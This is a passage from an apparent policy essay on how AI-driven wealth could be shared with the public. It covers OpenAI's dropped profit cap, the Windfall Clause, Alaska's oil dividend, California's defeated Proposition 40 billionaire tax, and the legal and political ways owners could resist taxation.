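Both routes face a commitment problem. On the private route, a company could start paying everyone and later stop. On the government route, owners could stop paying the state, or the state could stop paying the public. A simple repeated game shows what would keep a selfish payer paying. Each year the payer either pays an amount c or skips the payment. If it skips, there is a probability p that someone punishes it, and the punishment costs it S. It keeps paying only if

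c < p × S

Because the game continues, S includes later losses as well as immediate ones. At an interest rate of 5%, a boycott that cost the payer $20 billion a year for ever would be equivalent to a $400 billion fine today.

Suppose a company owes the public $100 billion a year, and the fine for skipping a payment is $300 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Average cost of skipping | Fine needed to make skipping unprofitable |
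|---|---|---|
| 50% | $150 billion | More than $200 billion |
| 20% | $60 billion | More than $500 billion |
| 1% | $3 billion | More than $10 trillion |
| 0% | Nothing | No fine is large enough |

The company pays if the chance of punishment is 50% but stops if it is 20%. At 1%, it would keep paying only if it risked losing more than $10 trillion, perhaps the whole company. A decisive strategic advantage would bring the chance close to zero, because nobody could enforce a punishment against its holder.

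Growth can also make the fine too small to deter non-payment, even if the courts stay as strong as before. If the company owes a fixed share of its income and that income quadruples, its annual payment rises from $100 billion to $400 billion, and a 50% chance of a $300 billion fine no longer deters it from withholding the money. The law would have to set the fine as a multiple of the missed payment.

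The government route depends on two such threats. Owners pay the state because it could punish them, and politicians pay the public because voters could remove them. If each threat had a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that both would still work after 50 years would be about 37%. A generous founder might pay without any threat, but the public would also need the founder's successors to be generous.

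### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made the best-known private promise to share AI income. When it created a for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced a profit cap (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and everything above that would go to its non-profit. The company expected that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff.

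Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the caps were by then in single digits, but OpenAI reportedly arranged for them to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a tenfold cap would rise to 62-fold after ten years and 383-fold after twenty. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

Scott Alexander guessed in Astral Codex Ten that the surplus might have become a basic income. He based this on Altman's interest in the idea and on what Altman said around the time OpenAI was founded. OpenAI had not promised anyone a payment. Only the non-profit had a claim to the surplus, and the company had said in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

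By the end of 2024, OpenAI wanted a conventional structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it decided to keep the non-profit in control but still planned to drop the profit caps. Altman wrote in a letter to staff (OpenAI, 2025) that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but did not in a world with many good AGI companies.

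Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a journalist's account of the restructuring, objects that the caps would matter only if OpenAI did extremely well. Investors would have had little reason to fight them unless they thought this might happen. Both arguments have some force. An investor with a 1% chance of a thousandfold return can expect ten times the stake on average without a cap, but only the stake back with a hundredfold cap. A rival without a cap would therefore attract money more easily, even if very few investors expected to reach the limit. But in the same example, the non-profit's claim on the surplus would be worth nine times the stake on average.

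### What the public got instead

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

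Whether this was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and staff could have taken the first $1 trillion before reaching their caps. The table leaves out the foundation's possible extra shares and any later dilution of its stake.

| Total value of OpenAI | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
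| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $31 trillion | $30 trillion | $8 trillion |

On these assumptions, the non-profit does better with shares if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that. Obsolete reached the $31 trillion figure by valuing OpenAI with Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth. The extra shares would narrow the gap, reportedly by hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. The non-profit gained money in ordinary futures but gave up most of its claim in the future where people would need that money to replace their wages.

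The foundation's first plans don't include cash payments either. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion for health research and protecting society against risks from AI. Alexander had worried about an outcome like this, in which investors took the gains from superintelligence and the public got some charitable projects. Split equally among everyone in the world, though, $130 billion would come to a single payment of about $16 each.

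The attorneys general could have challenged the deal in court. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a non-profit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions Jennings obtained in return for not objecting. The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. When directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

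These protections depend heavily on the people who run the non-profit. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to a change of control, but the non-profit's board may decide to give up its controlling shares. At the time of the deal, all but one member of that board also sat on the company's board. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

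Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, also tried to undo the change in court. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up gains reportedly worth between $134 billion and $180 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status. After a trial of about three weeks, the jury took less than two hours to reject his claims on 18 May 2026, and the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

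The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) notes that the jurors did not decide whether the company had enriched itself at the charity's expense. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal court, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

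OpenAI removed the cap while courts and regulators were still far stronger than it was. Officials used their power to keep the non-profit in charge but let the company remove the cap. The public had no contract to enforce, so it depended on two elected officials and a billionaire who was hostile to the company.

### A contract to share a windfall

O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a stricter kind of promise. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with world output. In their example, the rates work like income tax brackets:

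| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so the 20% rate would start at a profit of about $1.15 trillion. A company that earned twice that would owe about $240 billion, or $29 for each person alive. If its profits reached half of world output, it would owe about 22% of world output, which could support everyone. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the lowest bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% rate.

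Directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest, so shareholders might sue over such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the cost as it looked when the company signed. For a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, they put the expected cost of the promise at about $650 million, after discounting at 10% a year. That is some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain goodwill from customers, staff and governments. They compare the clause to share options, which can cost little when a company grants them and be worth billions later. To make the contract itself binding, they rely on American courts' willingness to enforce promises to charities.

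A company that signed the clause now would expect to pay little, because the windfall is unlikely. As the windfall became more likely, companies would have less reason to sign and signatories would have more reason to get out of it. No AI company appears to have signed such a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues cited OpenAI's profit cap as a precedent, but OpenAI has since abandoned the cap.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains why a company might break the contract even if the courts still worked. Courts usually order someone who breaks a contract to compensate the other side for its loss, and they refuse to enforce penalties far out of proportion to the other side's interest in the contract. Suppose a company owes $240 billion, has an 80% chance of losing in court and would spend $5 billion on lawyers. Refusing to pay would cost it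 $197 billion on average, $43 billion less than it owes. In the repeated game, the punishment is about as large as the payment, so it deters the company only if it is almost certain.

A company could also break the contract before it had earned a windfall, for example by selling its technology to another firm that had not signed. A judge would then have to estimate how likely the company had been to earn more than 1% of world output, and might dismiss that prospect as speculation. The law student suggests letting a panel of experts decide, or having the company promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more likely to order a company to hand those over.

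O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world. It might find loopholes, win every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and giving the charity that distributes the money both a stake in the company and access to any AI the company could use in court. These measures would help against a company with good lawyers, but not against one that could ignore a judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues say that whether the rule of law survives such AI is a problem far beyond their clause.

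### From gifts to shares

If promises are this weak, people might be safer owning part of what produces the income. Trammell and Ho's ranking by control over capital also has philanthropy at the bottom and, at the top, machines that people could switch off:

| Proposal | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Payments without any law | Donors can stop |
| Universal basic income | A legal payment, and a vote on its size | A legislature can cut it, or owners can refuse the tax |
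| Sovereign wealth fund | Public shares, with votes and dividends | Politicians can spend the income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in each person's own name | People can sell them, and companies can dilute them |
| Basic capital with switches | Physical control over some machines | Sabotage, theft and accidents |

Trammell and Ho imagine a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners refuse to cooperate with any owner who does not give to the public. Each would then give to keep the others' cooperation. In the repeated game, S would be the lost cooperation, which could be very large. But a shock or a new deal among the owners could end the arrangement, and the public would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

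A basic income at least gives people a legal claim, and they could use some of the money to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might hand out shares anyway. People who are used to living on wages may save too little, and a large fund may be able to invest in private companies that small savers cannot. Widespread ownership could also make it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone else, which would protect even people who would never have bought shares.

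In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning fear that owners might be strong enough to avoid paying by the time a basic income or the Windfall Clause became necessary. They would rather spread capital and skills beforehand, as the United States did when it gave veterans of the Second World War education and loans for homes and businesses. Those veterans still had to work for a living, so their success is weak evidence that the same approach would help people whose skills nobody needs.

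### How Alaska cut its dividend

Alaska has run a public fund for longer than any AI scheme has existed. In 1976, shortly before oil began flowing from a giant field, its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982, it has used part of the investment income to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children.

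The dividend rests on an ordinary law and has no constitutional protection. Politicians left it alone for more than thirty years, partly because it was popular. In 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's income on public services, about 83% said no. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the dividend every year, like other spending, and that a governor can veto it.

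Voters responded by electing Mike Dunleavy governor in 2018 after he promised to restore the full dividend, but legislators have paid less than the old formula in most years since. Alaska has no state income tax, so a larger dividend leaves less of the fund's income for schools and other services. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The old formula would have paid more than three times as much.

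The constitutional rule has worked, since no legislature has spent the principal. Changing the rule would take two thirds of both houses and a majority of voters, but a governor could cut the dividend with a veto. A fund for AI income should therefore protect the payment as well as the capital, perhaps with a constitutional formula that ties the payment to the fund's value. Sanders's bill would give neither constitutional protection, so a later Congress could repeal the whole law.

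Alaskans had wages to fall back on when their dividend shrank. People who lived entirely on a dividend would fight much harder to keep it, which should make politicians more careful about cutting it. But if politicians cut it anyway, those people would have nothing else to live on until the next election.

### Shares people own and machines they could stop

With universal basic capital, a government that wanted to save money would have to confiscate shares from millions of private accounts. In the United States, the constitution would normally require it to compensate the owners, and other shareholders would worry that their own property was next. The public's shares would be even safer if they were the same class as the founders' shares. A company that stopped paying dividends to the public would then have to stop paying them to its founders too, although it could still reward the founders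 through salaries or side deals.

Dilution could still shrink the public's stake. If the public owned 30% of a company and the company doubled its share count by issuing new shares to insiders, the public's stake would fall to 15%. A law could forbid this or give the public a matching number of new shares, as Sanders's bill would. But share ownership is also a legal claim, so a company that could ignore a tax demand could also ignore the public's shares.

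Trammell and Ho's last proposal is meant to get around this. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that let its owner direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. People could then stop machines much as workers once went on strike. Trammell and Ho offer this mainly to illustrate how far control could go, and warn that building ways to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly. A hacker or a foreign army might trigger many of the devices at once, and thieves could force people to hand theirs over.

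The switches would also have to be on machines that the rest of the economy needs. If citizens controlled a tenth of the data centres and the rest could run without that tenth, switching it off would mostly cost the citizens their own income. Controlling power stations or chip factories that the rest of the economy could not easily replace would give them much more leverage. In the repeated game, that leverage would restore both the chance of punishment and its size, without a court.

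That leverage would fade if owners could build new machines without switches. If every machine had a switch today and the number of machines doubled each year, with no switches in the new ones, only about 3% would have one after five years. A government would have to require switches in new machines too, and inspect factories for compliance. Owners would have good reason to fight that rule from the start.

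## How owners could resist through courts, ballots and relocation

Owners can already fight a tax by going to court, advertising against it or moving to another state. In California in 2026, they used two of these methods, and were preparing to use the third, against Proposition 40, a trade union's proposal to tax the state's billionaires. It was not a tax on AI, but many of the fortunes it would have taxed came from technology companies, and the largest donor to the campaign against it was a co-founder of Google.

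### California's billionaire tax

The union represents health workers and wanted to replace money lost to federal health care cuts. Its measure would have taxed anyone who had more than $1 billion and was living in California on 1 January 2026. They would have owed 5% of their whole net worth, excluding real estate and most pensions, with a lower rate for people just above $1 billion. Officials would have valued each fortune as of 31 December 2026, and owners could have paid in 2027, or over five years for an extra charge.

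Shares in private companies are hard to value, especially those in AI companies that lose money. According to the text in GrowSF's *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, a private company would normally have been valued at its book value plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit. But the value could not be lower than the one investors had given it in any funding round of the previous two years, so a company like Anthropic would have been valued at $965 billion despite its losses. The text also presumed that a person's stake was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 10% of the shares and 50% of the votes would have owed 2.5% of the company's value, a quarter of their actual stake, unless they could prove that this was far too much.

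Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* estimated $40 billion, and argued that California would end up $25 billion worse off because departing billionaires would stop paying income tax there. That implies lost income tax worth about $65 billion in today's money. In the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the state's Legislative Analyst was less pessimistic, predicting "tens of billions" from the tax and a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knew how many billionaires had avoided the tax, or would.

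### Six departures

The union filed its measure 77 days before the residence date, which gave owners time to leave. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, counted six of the state's 214 billionaires who had reportedly left by that date. They would have owed about $27 billion, roughly a quarter of what supporters hoped to raise. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, accounted for about $25 billion of that. When ownership is this concentrated, a tax can lose much of its revenue even if few owners leave.

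They might still have owed the tax. California's tax office looks at where people really live, and supporters argued that nobody could fully relocate in 77 days. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly left after the deadline, so he would still have owed about $10 billion if the courts had accepted that deadline.

Research on people less wealthy than billionaires suggests that few move because of tax. The California Budget Center cites a study which found that about 535 of nearly 67,000 taxpayers in the state's top bracket left after its 2012 income tax increase. Wealth taxes seem to have a larger effect. In Spain and Switzerland, where rates differ between regions, one percentage point on the rate changed the number of people liable by around 8–10%. Simply multiplying that by five, for a 5% tax, would mean that 40–50% of California's billionaires would leave.

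But the Spanish and Swiss taxes are charged every year. At an interest rate of 5%, paying 5% once costs as much as paying 0.25% every year for ever. On the same estimate, an annual tax of that size would drive out only 2–2.5% of owners. This is close to the share who reportedly left, although six people are too few to confirm the estimate. The comparison also assumes that owners believed they would pay only once. The legislature could have amended the act by a two-thirds vote, and opponents warned that it would do so to extend the tax.

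An earlier residence date would have stopped people from escaping the tax by leaving in time, but would also have made the tax easier to attack as retroactive. A national tax is largely safe from people moving to avoid it. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and Sanders's levy would fall on companies, so a founder would gain nothing by moving from San Francisco to Miami. Governor Gavin Newsom, the most prominent opponent of Proposition 40, argued that billionaires could dodge a state tax by leaving, and proposed a national tax on loans they take out against their assets.

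### How far money decided the vote

Opponents of California's Prop 40 billionaire tax outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The Santa Clara's *California Voters Reject Prop. 40 Billionaire Tax* (2026) puts the billionaires' spending at $378 million. The main opposition group raised $333.1 million, including $102 million from Brin, according to ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026).

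Brin's donation was less than 1% of the $12 billion he might have owed, so it was worth making if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by one percentage point. The Hoover Institution notes that billionaires who were sure they had left in time would not have needed to spend so much. With AI income at stake, the sums would be larger on both sides, but the people who would gain from a tax would still find it harder to raise money than the few who would pay it.

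Support fell during the campaign. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited early polling in which 54% of likely voters backed the tax, and LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026) reported 52% in September. Bramwell's *Poll* (2026) reported 46% in late October, with 52% opposed. Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026) reported that 53.8% of the votes counted were against the tax when the Associated Press called the result on 9 November. The campaign would therefore have decided the outcome if it turned about 4% of voters against the tax, and with that much money it could well have done so.

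However, a similar tax lost in 2022 even though its supporters, chiefly the ride-hailing company Lyft, outspent its opponents. Californians rejected the extra tax on incomes above $2 million by about 58% to 42%, after early polls had shown a majority in favour. Newsom campaigned against that tax too. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the defeat of Proposition 40 as part of voters' long habit of rejecting or limiting taxes.

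Some potential allies also opposed the measure, including the state's largest teachers' union, the doctors' association and the organisation that represents Planned Parenthood's Californian affiliates. California's constitution guarantees schools a minimum level of funding that rises with state revenue. The teachers objected that the drafters had exempted the new tax from that rule so that more of the money would go to health care. Opponents told voters that the exemption would cost schools $3 billion a year.

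On the same day, voters approved Proposition 3, which made an existing high-income tax permanent. Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), in *Tax the rich — sometimes*, conclude that Californians want to tax the rich but want tax officials to stay away from personal assets. The two votes aren't quite comparable, because voters had already approved the high-income tax twice. The results do suggest that a tax is easier to keep than to introduce, which is another reason to start taxing AI income early at a low rate.

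Spending probably helped defeat Proposition 40 and may have been decisive. But the 2022 result suggests that the proposition could have lost anyway because the governor opposed it. A measure backed by the governor and the teachers might have survived the same advertisements.

### A ban that will outlast the campaign

The billionaires also put two measures of their own on the ballot. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programmes that depend on new earmarked taxes. It would also have cancelled any tax on the same ballot that, like Proposition 40, exempted itself from the state's spending limit. Proposition 42 would have banned new taxes on owning financial assets, business interests, intellectual property and other personal property, along with most retroactive taxes. Even if a majority had approved all three, either measure could have overridden Proposition 40 by winning more votes.

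Proposition 42 passed. It led with 54% when officials had counted nearly 60% of the expected votes (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Billionaires had given $159 million to promote it, but Newsom also endorsed it, and firefighters' and police unions presented it as a way to protect pensions.

California's legislature therefore can't tax the ownership of AI shares unless voters amend the constitution again. The union plans another attempt in 2028, but would now have to overturn the ban as well as win support for a tax. Congress can still tax AI companies based in California. But owners had responded to a proposed tax on one year's wealth by winning lasting protection from such taxes in the state, at a time when they still needed other people's votes.

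### From Pollock to Moore

Owners who lose a vote can go to court. The US Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax, which means dividing it among the states by population. A direct tax that raised $7 trillion would have to collect about $60 billion in Mississippi, which has just under 1% of Americans and very few owners of AI companies, so in practice Congress can't tax wealth this way. (Hoover's complaint that Proposition 40 lacked fair apportionment concerned a different rule, about how far one state may tax wealth connected with other states.)

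In 1894 Congress introduced a 2% tax on incomes above $4,000. Charles Pollock, who owned ten shares in a New York trust company, sued to stop the company from paying it. The Supreme Court had accepted an income tax in 1881, but in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Co.* (1895) five of the nine justices ruled that taxing the income from property was the same as taxing the property itself. That made it a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. Congress had not done so, and the Court struck down the whole income tax nine months after it became law.

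The states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment in 1913, four years after Congress proposed it and 18 years after the Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in Pollock. The amendment allows Congress to tax "incomes, from whatever source derived" without apportioning the tax among the states by population. If AI income doubled every five years, owners would be earning about 12 times as much from AI after an 18-year delay. An amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, so owners could block one by winning over 13 states, and the 13 least populous have less than 5% of the US population.

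The Sixteenth Amendment covers income, and lawyers have long argued about what that includes. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not tax a shareholder on extra shares her company had issued to her, because she still owned the same fraction of the business. Many lawyers concluded that a gain becomes income only when the owner realises it, for instance by selling, and AI fortunes consist largely of unrealised gains.

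*Moore v. United States* (2024) left open whether the Sixteenth Amendment requires income to be realised before it is taxed. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in an Indian company that made farm tools. The company reinvested its profits and paid them nothing, but a 2017 law taxed American shareholders on such profits, and the Moores owed $14,729. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the company had realised the income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. He said the ruling did not cover taxes on wealth or on the rising value of assets. Four of the nine justices, including two who voted to uphold the tax, wrote or joined opinions saying that the Sixteenth Amendment requires realisation.

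A tax on the profits of AI companies is therefore legally safe, and Congress could probably also tax shareholders on profits that a company keeps. But the courts might strike down a yearly tax on the rising value of their shares.

### Four claims against a levy in shares

Sanders's levy, payable in new shares, is harder to classify because it would take a fraction of a company's value, whatever its income. Owners seem most likely to bring four legal claims.

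**Apportionment.** Companies would argue that a tax of half a company's value is a tax on property, which Congress must apportion among the states by population. The government would reply that the levy is an excise, a tax on an activity, which does not have to be apportioned. The government has good precedents. In 1911, before the Sixteenth Amendment, the Supreme Court upheld a 1% tax on company profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Congress later charged companies a yearly excise based on the value of their capital stock, and courts upheld that too. But its rate was at most 0.1%, and judges might doubt that a charge 500 times as high is still an excise on doing business.

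The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property taken for public use. Courts almost never apply this to taxes, even very high ones, but Sanders's levy would give the government part-ownership of companies, with votes and board seats. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a scheme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year, so that the government could support prices. Eight of the nine justices agreed that this was a taking, even though the growers might receive some of the proceeds. AI companies would argue that the same reasoning applies to taking half of a company.

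The government could answer that existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each would carry only half as much of the profit and voting power. If the owners' claim succeeded in court, the government would have to pay them what the shares were worth, and the levy would raise nothing.

The constitutional ban on retroactive laws applies only to criminal punishment. For taxes, the Supreme Court asks whether Congress had a legitimate purpose and acted reasonably. In 1994 it unanimously upheld a change to a tax deduction that reached back about 14 months. Sanders's levy would fall due 90 days after the law passed. It would take wealth built up earlier, as any property tax does.

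**Singling out firms.** Congress may not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. Sanders's bill names no company, covers many of them and punishes none for past conduct, so a challenge on this ground looks weak. It would be stronger if a president or Congress aimed a tax at one critic. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that a Louisiana tax on the advertising revenue of large newspapers violated the freedom of the press. The tax applied to 13 papers, 12 of which opposed the politician Huey Long. An AI company that had quarrelled with the government could make a similar argument about its own speech.

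The taking claim looks strongest against this levy, followed by the apportionment claim. Courts treated two of these claims differently in the dispute over Richard Nixon's papers. After he resigned, Congress passed a law that named him and put the government in control of his papers and tapes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that the law was not a bill of attainder. In 1992 an appeals court ruled that it was a taking, and the government eventually paid his estate $18 million.

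The two leading claims also reinforce each other. To avoid paying compensation, the government has to insist that the levy is a tax, and it must then show why it need not apportion that tax. A different design could reduce both risks. The table gives a rough judgement based on these cases:

| Design | Risk from the apportionment rule | Risk from the taking claim |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tax on company profits | Very low | Very low |
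| Yearly cash charge on a company's value | Moderate | Low |
| Yearly tax on shareholders' unrealised gains | High | Low |
| Half of the company in new shares | Moderate | High |

The safest design raises nothing from a company without profits. As a compromise, the government could set the levy in dollars and let companies pay in cash or shares. Fast-growing companies would often choose shares because they had little cash, and the government could argue that it had only accepted the shares as payment. Judges might reject this argument if the bill were too large for any company to pay in cash.

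### When foreign owners sue under a treaty

Foreign owners can sometimes also challenge a tax under an investment treaty. In thousands of these treaties, governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for expropriation. Most let an investor bring a claim directly to a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, without going through the local courts. The tribunal normally can't cancel a tax, but it can order the government to pay damages. If the government refuses, the investor can try to seize the government's commercial property in other countries.

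In 2006, as oil prices rose, Ecuador began taking 50% of what foreign oil companies earned above a reference price, and in 2007 it raised this to 99%. Burlington Resources, an American subsidiary of ConocoPhillips, brought a claim in 2008 under the treaty between the United States and Ecuador. After Burlington and its partner stopped paying the levy, officials seized some of their oil. The partners then halted work, and in 2009 the government took over the oil fields.

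In 2012 the tribunal ruled that the takeover of the fields was an expropriation, but that even the 99% levy was not, because Burlington's investment could still make money. In 2017 it awarded Burlington about $380 million, and awarded Ecuador about $42 million for damage to the environment and infrastructure. The two sides settled for $337 million that December, more than nine years after the claim began.

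The arbitrators made much the same distinction as the justices in the raisin case. A government could take nearly all of a windfall in money, but had to pay when it took the property that produced it. A country that taxed a foreign company's data centre heavily would probably be in a stronger legal position than one that demanded half of it.

Treaties would matter less to the United States. Japan has no such treaty with it, so SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, would have to rely on American courts. Singapore has one, and its sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic. But American treaties usually let investors challenge a tax only as an expropriation, and let the two countries' tax authorities block the claim by agreeing that no expropriation took place.

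Poorer countries have more to fear from such lawsuits. An American AI company could own its data centre through a subsidiary in the Netherlands, which has investment treaties with many of them, and sue under the treaty. Even a case the government expected to win could cost it millions of dollars in legal fees and take most of a decade. Since the revenue from the tax would be uncertain, a finance minister might drop it before anyone sued.

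### Who holds the money during the case

A lawsuit can defeat a tax, as Pollock did, or narrow it, as the 1920 ruling on new shares did. It can also delay a tax that the courts eventually uphold. The delay helps owners more if they can keep the disputed money until the ruling than if they must pay first.

The Moores' case ended six and a half years after Congress passed the tax, but the delay cost the government nothing. An 1867 law generally bars people from suing to stop the federal government from collecting a tax, so they usually pay first and then ask for a refund, as the Moores did. Pollock got around this by suing a company in which he held shares, and an investor in an AI company might try the same. A judge might also decide that a refund could not undo the transfer of half a company and its board seats, and suspend the levy until the case was over.

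Delaying a tax is worth more to owners whose wealth grows quickly. According to Hoover's figures, the wealth of California's billionaires rose by 144% in three years, or about 35% a year. One year's growth was therefore about seven times what Proposition 40 would have taken. An owner who could delay such a tax for a year and invest the money would still make a large profit after paying interest and legal fees.

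A levy in shares is easier to attack in court than a cash tax, but it loses much less to delay when a company is growing fast. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, its value doubles every year, and a lawsuit holds up the tax for four years. The company is then worth $16 trillion. If the government wins a cash tax of half the original value, with 7% interest, it receives about $660 billion. If it wins half of the shares, it receives $8 trillion, provided the company has not moved its best assets elsewhere in the meantime. The owners would still have had four years of undivided control, and could have spent some of the gains on changing the law.

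The drafters of Proposition 40 had expected lawsuits and set rules to shorten them:

- Anyone who wanted to challenge the whole act had 60 days after the vote to sue, and only one court could hear the case.
- That court was to try to rule by 1 April 2027. Appeals would go straight to the state's Supreme Court, which was to aim for a decision by 1 November.
- If judges rejected the residence or valuation date, the act would use the earliest date they allowed, so that the tax itself survived.
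- If the state's attorney general declined to defend the act, any citizen could do so, and the state would cover reasonable costs.

Together these rules were meant to produce a final ruling within a year of the vote. But a state can't set deadlines for federal courts, where billionaires would probably also have sued.

Congress could also send challenges to a special panel of judges with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, as it has done for some election laws. During the case, an independent trustee could hold the new shares without voting them, which would make suspending the law harder to justify and stop owners from diluting the shares. The same law could include a second tax, such as a higher rate on company profits, that would start automatically if judges struck down the first. Owners who won in court would still owe tax, so they would have less reason to spend years on a case.

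## Whether owners could resist by force

Owners who had lost the vote and the court case, and had no cheaper country to move to, would have to pay or fight. Most taxpayers never think of fighting because they would lose. Suppose that losing means forfeiting everything. An owner who accepts a tax at rate τ keeps 1 − τ of the income. An owner who fights keeps all of it with probability p, and nothing otherwise. Fighting pays only if

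p > 1 − τ

An owner facing a tax of one third would need a better than 67% chance of winning to expect to gain by fighting. That threshold would be 90% for a 10% tax and 10% for a 90% tax. The real thresholds are higher because weapons cost money and failed rebels may go to prison. A moderate tax gives owners little reason to fight unless new technology makes them likely to win.

### Fight, pay or leave

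Owners who can move their wealth have less need to fight. The political scientist Boix (2015), in *Empirical Evidence*, argues that inequality and the mobility of assets largely determine whether a country becomes a democracy. Where incomes are fairly equal, voters ask for little redistribution, so the rich can bear the tax. Where the rich can move their wealth elsewhere, they have less to fear from voters. Where wealth is very unequal and cannot be moved, as with plantations or mines, owners tend to support authoritarian rule. Boix tests this argument with data on regimes and political conflict from 1850 to 1990.

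Whether owners resist also depends on the cost of repression. If a tax would cost them $300 billion a year and holding down the public would cost $400 billion, they are better off paying the tax. If cheap armed machines cut the cost of repression to $50 billion, they are better off refusing.

AI wealth is extremely unequal but fairly mobile, since a company can install its next chips in another country. Boix's theory implies that most owners would rather leave than fight. An international agreement that closed the tax havens would make AI income much easier to tax, but it would also remove the owners' peaceful alternative to fighting.

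Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think Boix has the motive backwards, and that newly rich groups push for democracy to protect their property from rulers who might seize it. They find that autocracies are less likely to democratise when landholding is unequal, but more likely to when incomes are unequal. Britain's Gini coefficient for income was 0.51 when it extended the vote in 1867, whereas China, which did not democratise, had a coefficient of only 0.24 in 1880. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found conflict over distribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000, so something else must explain many of the others.

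If Ansell and Samuels are right, AI owners have a selfish reason to defend constitutional government. A coup might free them from a tax of one third, but whoever commanded the troops could then seize their companies. This reason would not apply to an owner who expected to command the troops.

### Whether levelling takes a catastrophe

In *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality*, the historian Scheidel (2017) attributes every large fall in inequality on record to four forces: mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague. The world wars wiped out fortunes through destruction, inflation and very high taxes. Communist revolutionaries expropriated owners. When states collapsed, the rich lost the offices and protection that had made them rich. Plagues killed so many workers that wages rose and rents fell. In Scheidel's account, even land reform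 has reduced inequality most when backed by violence or the threat of it.

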